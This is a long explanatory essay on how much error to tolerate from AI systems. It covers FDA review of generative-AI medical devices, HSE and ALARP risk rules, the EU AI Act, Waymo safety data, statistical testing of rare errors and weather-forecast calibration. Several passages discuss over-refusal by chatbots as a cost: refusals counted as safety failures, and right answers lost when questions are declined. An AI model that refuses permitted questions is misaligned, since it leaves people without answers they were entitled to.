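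IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. In 2024 a competitor, AEYE Health, received clearance for an autonomous system that works with a handheld camera. Retinal Physician reports that AEYE's system has a sensitivity of 92% to 93% and a specificity of 89% to 94%, and that it gives a result for more than 99% of patients. The two companies ran different trials, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for IDx-DR.

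### The FDA and generative AI

The FDA can regulate only software that counts as a medical device. Congress has excluded some decision support software, including programs that give recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent updates to its guidance on decision support and wellness products as somewhat deregulatory. A company can therefore avoid device review by choosing what it builds and how it describes it. McCarty (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that professional use of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, could bring the company under FDA regulation.

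A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission when it makes a significant change to AI that counts as a device. Under the FDA's final guidance of August 2025, it can file a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, those changes need no further submission.

The FDA discussed generative AI with its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024 and November 2025. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the policy was still to come. It may take months or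 years, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

Whether the FDA has authorised a device built on a language model depends on what one counts. After the discussion paper appeared, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. However, the law firm McGuireWoods reported that in June 2026 a company called UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing language models.

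FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. Its public *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes an app that adults with type 2 diabetes use to report their glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A clinician sets the insulin plan, and the software computes each instruction from the clinician's settings. The summary does not mention a language model. The company tested whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but the summary's entry under "clinical studies" is "not applicable".

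Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) interprets this as a conversational layer around fixed dosing rules. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with such clearances, was not certain whether UpDoc's announcement referred to this clearance or a later one. If it referred to this one, both accounts can be right, since the FDA would have reviewed a dose calculator and the language model would only talk to the patient. No known authorisation lets a language model decide treatment.

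In September 2026 the FDA cleared software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The software is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. Several generative products have a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up review but does not authorise the product. The latest went to software that drafts radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In the FDA's TEMPO pilot, companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent, although some US states have banned AI therapy.

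### What a general chatbot lacks

Unlike IDx-DR, which receives photographs of retinas, a chatbot receives whatever people type. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as acknowledging that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample. The agency also lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use as a risk. A general chatbot has no medical intended use if its provider does not offer it for one, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

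Device tests also need a reference standard, an accepted way to establish the truth. Glucose readings can be checked against a laboratory method, but no equivalent exists for deciding whether a parent should take a feverish child to hospital at 2 a.m., and competent doctors may disagree. However, some device tests also rely on human judgement, such as the test of IDx-DR, whose reference came from people grading photographs. And many questions that people ask chatbots, such as the maximum dose of a common drug, have answers that an evaluator can look up.

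The third difference is that a cleared device stays the same unless its manufacturer changes it under the rules. UpDoc's change plan lets the company add languages or new insulin products, for example, but every update must pass all its tests and leave the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. A language model can give different answers to the same question. A company that builds on someone else's model may also find that the provider has updated it. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including a commitment to announce updates, but it acknowledges that they have little incentive to do so.

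### Testing one use at a time

A company could test an AI system for a single use, such as advising adults on insulin, as it would any other device. The FDA is considering this approach. Its proposal would require manufacturers to test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the model inside. The amount of testing would depend on both how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be.

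Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, likens the grid to ISO 14971, with a system's independence standing in for the probability of harm. Independence is a rough substitute, because a supervised system that is often wrong can do more damage than an independent one that rarely is. The error rate is not on either axis and would be accounted for in the tests. Covington points out that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

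The tests would resemble a doctor's training, with examinations followed by supervised practice. The manufacturer would first use benchmarks to test, among other things, whether the product recognises emergencies, stays within its intended use and gives the same advice when someone rephrases a question. False confidence, excessive refusals and sending everyone to the emergency department would all count as safety failures. The manufacturer would then confirm the results with real cases or actors playing patients, or by running the product in a clinic with its answers hidden from staff. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians.

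This answers much of the objection, and UpDoc suggests that a narrow product can get through even the existing rules. But a conversation may go beyond the use a company defines on paper. A patient who starts with a question about her insulin may move on to chest pain, and the manufacturer then has to show that the product detects this and refers her to someone. The FDA therefore wants to assess whole conversations.

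A larger problem is that regulating products for a specific medical use doesn't cover the general chatbots people use for the same purpose. At the 2025 advisory meeting, a researcher cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health, MedTech Dive reports. If strict rules delay tested products or make them expensive, more people could turn to untested chatbots. A lawyer told the same outlet that most companies with generative tools are avoiding regulated uses until the FDA clarifies its requirements. So the device approach works best for products that companies want to sell as medical, and general chatbots need some other rule for the medical questions people will still ask them.

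### Monitoring after sale

Manufacturers must report adverse events once a device is on the market. For generative AI, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies would periodically repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

The numbers support part of this idea. Monitoring can find rare harms that a trial of ordinary size would probably miss. If 1 answer in 5,000 does serious harm, a trial with 900 answers has about an 84% chance of containing no seriously harmful answer. Researchers would need about 15,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The hypothetical service gives that many in 22 minutes.

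Innolitics, which has an interest in the matter, argues that lighter testing before sale with more monitoring afterwards would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. The firm does not address the patients who would rely on a device's answers before monitoring found a dangerous fault. This trade is easier to defend for a device that assesses poison ivy than for one that assesses chest pain. Lenz, who advises device companies, notes that the FDA has offered such a trade before, in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

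Monitoring also depends on someone noticing the error. A broken pump is obvious, but a patient who receives a plausible wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, and so may never report it. Clinicians can find such errors by reviewing samples of conversations, but 15,000 conversations is a lot to read, and a transcript rarely shows what the patient did next. To estimate the harm, the manufacturer would have to follow up with patients or obtain their medical records.

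## How low an error rate is low enough

A glucose meter has to meet a numerical accuracy limit, but no such limit applies to the provider of a general answering service. A regulator that wanted to set one could limit the risk to each user, require every reasonable precaution, compare the service with what people would otherwise use, or cap the total harm. The same service can satisfy one of these rules and fail another.

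The hypothetical service answers a million questions a day, gets 2% of them wrong and causes 200 serious harms a day. Some of the rules concern deaths, so suppose that one serious harm in 1,000 is fatal and that each user asks one question a day. The service then has a million users, and its errors kill 73 people a year.

### A limit on the risk to one person

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out limits of this kind in its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The highest tolerable annual risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the good of society. HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The approach dates back to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines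 on tolerable risk as a basis for public debate.

With 73 deaths a year among a million users, the average user's yearly risk of death is 1 in 13,700, just inside the limit for the public. For a user who asks five questions a day, the risk is 1 in 2,740, well outside the limit. The regulator would have to decide whether to apply the limit to the average user or to heavier users.

Staying within HSE's limits would not be much of an achievement, because HSE derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. HSE itself says the limits "rarely bite". In the late 1990s, the gas supply killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, and HSE still took action over landlords who skipped safety checks. The service's average user would face about 110 times the risk from gas.

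### As low as reasonably practicable

British law also requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal defined the term in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A mine owner had to weigh each risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

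In between, the cost of a safety measure has to be weighed against its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document on chemical sites that the regulator has since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before they became grossly disproportionate. Suppose a second AI model that checked every answer would prevent 30 of the service's 73 deaths a year. The benefit would be £49.5 million a year, or about 14 pence for each of its 365 million answers. At a factor of ten, the provider would have to add the check unless it cost more than about £1.36 per answer. An automated check would probably cost far less, so a service without one would fail this test.

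Some precautions burden users more than they burden the provider. If the service declined to answer 10% of questions, as in the earlier example, users would lose about 545 right answers for each serious harm prevented, and some of those answers would have prevented harm too.

ALARP does not produce an error rate, because it tests whether a company has taken every reasonable precaution. A service that is wrong 0.1% of the time can therefore fail for omitting a cheap fix, even if one that is wrong 2% of the time passes. HSE does not treat a standard as reasonably practicable just because a few companies have adopted it, so competitors would not automatically have to match one developer's unusually accurate model. HSE uses ALARP together with the limits on individual risk, which a company may not exceed however much a precaution costs.

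### Comparators and caps

The comparator rule allows a system that does no worse than whatever people would otherwise use, such as a professional or an older tool. A service with an error rate between 1% and 3% would pass if the alternative is human advisers who get 3% of the same questions wrong, but fail if it is an older search tool that gets 1% wrong.

A cap on total harm limits the product of the error rate, the volume of use and the share of errors that do harm. The service exceeds a cap of 100 serious harms a day, so its provider must halve either its error rate or its traffic. If traffic grew tenfold, the error rate would have to fall to 0.1%. HSE recognises the concern behind such a cap, noting that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society will not accept.

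Capping each company's harms leaves a loophole. If ten companies shared the traffic equally, each would cause 20 serious harms a day and stay under the cap, but the total would still be 200. A regulator could cap the whole market instead, but would then have to divide the allowance among competitors. A cap also doesn't count the 980,000 right answers.

| Rule | Limit in this example | The service | Result |
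|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to one person | 1 death a year per 10,000 users | 1 per 13,700 | Passes |
| ALARP | Add the second check if it costs under £1.36 an answer | No second check | Fails |
| Comparator | Human advisers wrong 3% of the time | Wrong 2% of the time | Passes |
| Total harm | 100 serious harms a day | 200 a day | Fails |

The human error rate and the cap are invented, and different values would reverse those results. A provider that can choose its own rule after seeing its test results can usually find one it passes.

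### The AI Act's residual-risk clause

The EU's AI Act requires a judgement about acceptable risk but sets no numerical limit. Article 9, the act's risk management clause, requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance to suit the intended purpose. IDx-DR's developers similarly fixed their sensitivity and specificity targets before the trial.

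The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because it didn't let providers take cost into account. They predicted that companies would stop at an arbitrary point and obscure their reasons, and they preferred a reasonableness test that would make companies justify where they stopped. The final wording requires only what is technically feasible, but it still doesn't mention cost. Taken literally, it could require a chatbot to decline to answer whenever it might be wrong, since declining is always technically feasible.

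Fraser and Bello y Villarino also argue that acceptability is a value judgement, so regulators and the people affected should have a say. This argument is strong because most providers would have certified their own compliance under the draft. An engineer can estimate that a hiring system wrongly rejects 2% of good candidates, but her technical expertise doesn't qualify her to decide on the candidates' behalf that 2% is acceptable.

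### "It errs less than people do"

People who favour releasing an AI system often argue that it makes fewer mistakes than humans. Written out in full, the argument needs several premises:

1. The system makes fewer errors at the task than people do.
2. Those people are the ones who would otherwise do the task.
3. The system's errors do no more harm than theirs, either in total or to any particular group.
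4. Nothing else of importance gets worse, such as the chance of holding someone responsible.
5. The human error rate is itself good enough.

If all five are true, the system may be used.

Driverless cars are the most developed case. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared cars operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company, with human drivers in four American cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo's own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, shows 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death instead of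 58.

The first premise is therefore well supported for these cars in these cities, though the size of the advantage depends on the method. In San Francisco, IIHS found its smallest clear advantage, 35%, while Waymo found its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%. The two analyses count different kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for where in each city its cars drive most. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's San Francisco figure may simply reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, IIHS found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for people, but the sample was small.

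Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of these crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

When an AI system's error rate is compared with that of people, the result can depend on which people are chosen. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi would want a comparison with sober professionals. A stricter comparison does not always change the result much. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features.

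Choosing a comparator for a chatbot is harder. Someone with a tax question might otherwise ask an accountant, a search engine or her brother. The chatbot could make more errors than the accountant and far fewer than the brother, so a company that wants to advertise the chatbot's accuracy will prefer to compare it with the brother.

Two systems with the same error rate can make different mistakes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of the mix of crash types, cites an earlier study in which Waymo had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's advantage was larger for the more harmful crashes, which supports the third premise. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. IIHS found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, so the other driver probably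 hit the Waymo in most of its rear-end collisions.

An average error rate can hide a group that is worse off. If the hypothetical service is wrong 1% of the time for nine users in ten and 11% of the time for everyone else, its overall error rate is still 2%. That is better than human advisers who are wrong 3% of the time for everyone, but one user in ten would get nearly four times as many wrong answers as they would from those advisers. That tenth might be people who write in a less common language. Article 9 addresses part of this problem by requiring providers to consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups. In Waymo's data, vulnerable road users also benefit, with injury crashes down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

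**Errors that every copy makes.** Suppose 50,000 people ask on the same day when voter registration closes. If each asks a different adviser, and advisers are wrong 2% of the time, about 1,000 people get a wrong date. If they all ask one model that is wrong on 2% of such questions and always gives the same answer, the expected number is also 1,000, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that all 50,000 get a wrong date, and otherwise nobody does.

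HSE is much stricter about harms that happen together. It proposes that an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. For an accident that kills exactly 50, this averages one death a century, while the service's 73 scattered deaths a year would fall within the limit on individual risk. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different kinds of risk. Shared errors also have an advantage, because a provider that discovers one can correct it in every copy at once, while retraining 50,000 advisers would take longer.

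A patient can ask a doctor to explain a mistake, complain to the licensing body or sue. A program has no licence to lose, but its provider or deployer can take over the doctor's responsibility. If neither does, the fourth premise fails. Being held responsible also gives people a reason to be more careful next time.

### What people say they would accept

The fifth premise treats the human error rate as the right standard. Some people want AI to meet a stricter one. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital that introduced an algorithm to detect osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. The algorithm misclassified the first patient. The team then asked staff at a radiology department meeting what error rate they would accept from people and from AI on this task. On average, 44 staff accepted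 11.3% from human readers and 6.8% from AI.

In earlier tests, human readers disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of such X-rays, and this algorithm disagreed with them on 13%. The algorithm was about as accurate as the people it worked with, but it made nearly twice as many errors as they would accept from it. The survey was small and informal. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded as an outlier one respondent who would accept an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the average acceptable error rate for AI to about 8.4%.

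Some, but not all, other studies find a similar double standard. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents wanted AI for disease screening to outperform the average specialist. For AI that only supports a specialist's decision, 80% wanted this, even though the specialist is there to catch its mistakes. The Swedish women in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* forgave radiologists for missing a cancer much more readily than they forgave AI, because they saw mistakes as part of being human. But the patients in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* cared much more about the error rate and whether the result was checked than about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

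Two of the Swedish women gave a better reason than human fallibility for holding AI to a stricter threshold. They said a radiologist who misses cancers affects a few patients a day, whereas an AI's systematic errors could be catastrophic. This is a good argument when many hospitals use the same software, but it doesn't apply when a single clinic uses it under supervision.

The opposite objection to the human standard is that it is too lax. Streetsblog USA, which campaigns for safer streets, called the bar set by human drivers far too low. If human drivers kill too many people, self-driving cars that kill slightly fewer still kill too many. This is mainly an argument for continuing to improve the cars, because keeping them off the road until they are much better would leave people with more dangerous human drivers in the meantime.

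### People who would otherwise get no help

Comparing a chatbot with a professional assumes that people can reach a professional. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous symptom and nobody to ask, and 40 of them would stay at home. A chatbot that wrongly reassures 5 of the 100 is worse than a nurse who would wrongly reassure 2. But if the other 95 follow its advice, 35 more people get to hospital than would have without it. Requiring the chatbot to match the nurse before it could be used would leave 35 more people at home.

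Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether a slightly less accurate machine might be worth having in hospitals with too few radiologists if it freed them for harder cases. They conclude that AI does not need a lower error rate than humans if it maintains reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments.

This is the best argument for a lenient threshold, but it applies only to people who have no better option. Someone who could have called the nurse may use the chatbot instead, which raises her chance of false reassurance from 2% to 5%. A provider could reduce this problem by having the chatbot first ask whether she can reach a nurse. In the longer term, a health authority might also stop paying for nurses because the chatbot exists, and then cite the shortage of nurses as the reason to accept the chatbot's errors.

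### Testing for rare errors

A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

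(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in all.

The four rules differ greatly in how easy they are to check. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 3% one, a tester must grade about 3,800 answers from the service and as many from human advisers. HSE's limit for the public is far harder to verify. For someone who asks one question a day, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is one death per 3.65 million answers, so the tester would need about 11 million answers with no deaths. The service gives that many in 11 days, but someone would have to find out what happened to each user. ALARP is easier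 to check because an inspector can look for missing precautions without measuring the risk precisely.

Even driverless cars have this problem. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to go about 300 million miles without one to show that they do better. Waymo's 271 million miles would be slightly too few even if they included no fatal crashes. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common.

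Testers also have to recognise failures. An automated grader that marks 0.3% of correct answers as wrong would report about 90 failures in 30,000 correct answers, and people would have to review each report. It is worse for a grader to accept wrong answers, because testers who never see them will believe the system made no errors.

### When the same question gets a different answer

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but a language model's answers are often not independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times.

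On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Small differences on single tries became large ones on the stricter measure, with Claude Opus 5.5's gap behind GPT-6.2 Astra growing from 6.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

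These figures do not predict everyday error rates. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, so the best models would pass a comparison with people. Nobody tested the raters for consistency, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

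A model may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, or it may get the same question wrong nearly every time. Testers can detect the first kind of error by repeating questions, but finding the second kind requires more questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are nearly all of the second kind. It was right on 97.8% of single tries, and it got at least one right answer in four tries on 97.9% of questions. Asking such a model 300 questions 100 times each reveals little more than asking each question once. By the rule of three, answering all 300 correctly shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

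Different models tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three caused few problems. A second model that checks the first may therefore miss some of its errors, which reduces the benefit a provider can claim for the check under ALARP (the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable).

### When real use differs from the test

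A test result applies to the questions in the test, and users may ask different ones. In the earlier example, medical questions made up 5% of the service's traffic and caused half of its 200 serious harms a day. If their share doubled to 10%, serious harms would rise to about 295 a day, even if the model was no less accurate on any kind of question. A provider that tracked only the overall error rate might not notice the increase.

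People may also use a system in a way its makers did not intend. The Copenhagen hospital had validated its algorithm on outside data, with satisfactory results. But the maker intended the software to assist a human reader, and the department used it to direct patients without immediate supervision, with a specialist reading the X-rays later. The software was now making decisions itself, with an error rate that had been tolerable for an assistant.

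Opinions about a threshold can also change with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* followed British hospital staff who used AI to prioritise chest X-rays. Beforehand, radiologists and radiographers expected many false alarms, said they would accept some, and preferred them to missed cancers. Once they had worked with the software, few found the number of false alarms acceptable. Staff who agree on a threshold before a system arrives may need to reconsider it after a few months.

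A provider can partly address this by drawing test questions from recent real use, grading medical and legal questions separately, and repeating the test whenever it changes the model. After a significant update, the old version's record of 30,000 answers without a known error is only indirect evidence about the new version. Article 9 also requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate risks identified through monitoring after release.

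Such monitoring needs a reliable record of what went wrong. Operators of driverless cars in the United States must report crashes, including minor ones, to the federal road safety agency, and both Waymo and outside researchers can count them. IIHS still concluded that the federal monitoring system needs improvement. Chatbot providers have no comparable public record of the harm their wrong answers do, so they could not yet produce the kind of evidence Waymo has.

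## How weather forecasters publish their uncertainty

Weather services keep a public record of their errors. Forecasters say how likely rain is, as they have never promised to be right about tomorrow, and they check afterwards how often it fell. An American meteorological journal published a discussion of percentage forecasts of rain as early as 1920.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that in the mid-1980s the US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts missed a hurricane's point of landfall by about 350 miles on average. The average miss later fell to about 100 miles. He adds that most forecasts for the public still give a single value, such as tonight's low temperature, with no indication of how far off it might be. The familiar exception is rain, which is forecast as a probability.

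### Scoring a probability

One dry day doesn't prove a 70% forecast of rain wrong, so forecasters need a score calculated over many days. Brier proposed the best-known one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that other scoring systems tempted forecasters to predict whatever would score well instead of what they believed.

Let *p* be the forecast chance of rain, and let *x* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *x*)² over all the forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier also added the matching penalty for "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

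| Forecast chance of rain | What happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Rain | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% | Dry | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 20% | Dry | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The score for these three forecasts is 0.54/3 = 0.18. Someone who said 50% every day would score 0.25. A forecaster who leaned the same way each day but with certainty (100%, 100% and 0%) would score 0.33, because the one mistake adds a full point to the total.

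Exaggerating doesn't pay on average either. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* but announces *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% but announces 100% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

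Forecasters also check their calibration. It should rain on about 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain. The check needs many days, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% a hundred times could easily see between 61 and 79 wet days.

Brier published a comparison of 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecaster gave a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, and when he gave 60% to 79%, it rained 40% of the time. He overstated the chance of rain in every band above 20%. But his forecasts were informative, because rain was more common when he gave a higher chance. Anyone who had seen these results could have read his "80% or more" as "about 50%".

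Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, on which lower is better, also reflects how well forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the days, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, while a constant 30% would have scored 0.42.

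### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters tend to predict bad weather too often because a missed storm seems worse than a false alarm, according to research that LeClerc cites. This mixes how likely the storm is, which the forecaster can estimate, with how much it would matter, which depends on who is using the forecast.

Suppose a farmer can cover her crop for €10, and hail would do €100 of damage to an uncovered crop. If the chance of hail is *p*, leaving the crop uncovered costs her 100*p* euros on average. She should cover it when 10 < 100*p*, which means when the chance of hail is above 10%. In general, if protection costs *C* and avoids a loss of *L*, it pays when

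*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

*L* includes only the loss that protection prevents. If the cover saved only half the crop, the farmer's threshold would be 20%.

Her neighbour has a larger field that costs €60 to cover and would also lose €100, so his threshold is 60%. If the chance of hail is 30%, she should cover her crop and he shouldn't. A forecaster who says only "hail" or "no hail" gives one of them bad advice, however good the forecast, and only the probability lets both choose well. The confidence target for abstaining is the same kind of threshold, but a provider that builds one into a chatbot sets it for every user.

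### Tornado warnings

The National Weather Service (NWS), the US government's forecasting agency, either issues a tornado warning for an area or doesn't, so it sets one threshold for everyone there. Someone with a basement loses half an hour by sheltering, while a hospital that moves its intensive care patients puts them at risk.

The agency publishes measures of both missed tornadoes and false alarms. Its detection rate is the average share of each tornado's duration that a warning covered, and its false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. The current goals are a detection rate of at least 72%, a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%, and an average lead time of at least 13 minutes. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the agency had met its false-alarm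 goal in 9 of 12 years since fiscal year 2011, but had consistently missed its detection and lead-time goals.

A goal that allows 71% of tornado warnings to be false alarms makes sense because sheltering is usually easy and staying in the path of a tornado can be fatal. The same allowance would look absurd in most fields. Graham (2026), presenting the agency's figures to emergency managers, counted 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, so the goal would have permitted about 2,140 false alarms.

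Missed tornadoes and false alarms trade off against each other. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President’s Budget* (2006) reports that 77% of tornado warnings in 2005 were false alarms, against a goal of 73%. The agency explained that, with the technology of the time, detecting more tornadoes meant more false alarms, and that emergency managers and the media found this "tolerable" in exchange for earlier and more complete warnings.

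In spring 2011, a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite timely warnings. Detection then declined, and more tornadoes struck without a warning. Bewley and colleagues could not establish why, but they cite *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) as evidence that forecasters had become more reluctant to warn because they wanted to avoid false alarms.

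These published figures need the same careful reading as a chatbot's error rate. Bewley and colleagues describe a warning that came 7 minutes after a tornado touched down. The people it hit first had no notice, but the official lead time was 2.65 minutes because the agency averages over every minute the tornado lasts. Since 2008, the agency has met its lead-time goal for the most destructive tornadoes, but the overall average hides this because 97% of tornadoes are weaker.

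A public record at least lets outsiders complain with evidence. In October 2026, after storms in the Southwest, former NWS meteorologist Gerard used the evaluation's findings in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (2026) to argue that recent staff cuts could not be the main cause of missed warnings. Gerard instead blames a long decline in the priority the agency gives to warnings. Better technology could ease the trade-off. *2025 In a Flash* (2025), the annual report of the government storm laboratory NSSL, describes a new system that helped forecasters alert local responders in Missouri more than two hours before a strong tornado.

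False alarms could lead to later deaths if people stop believing warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. They estimated that longer lead times and fewer false alarms matter about equally, so the National Weather Service could not save lives by trading one for the other.

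*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people in the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the real one, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. This result and the casualty study's can both be true, since one concerns what people do when warned and the other concerns casualties. But if residents don't know how often their local warnings are false, it is hard to see how the ratio could change their behaviour. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the casualty study didn't capture.

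### Decisions with and without probabilities

LeClerc tested whether ordinary people can use probabilities, in experiments at the University of Washington under the psychologist Susan Joslyn. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and could win small amounts of real money. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. They should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%, according to the cost-loss rule.

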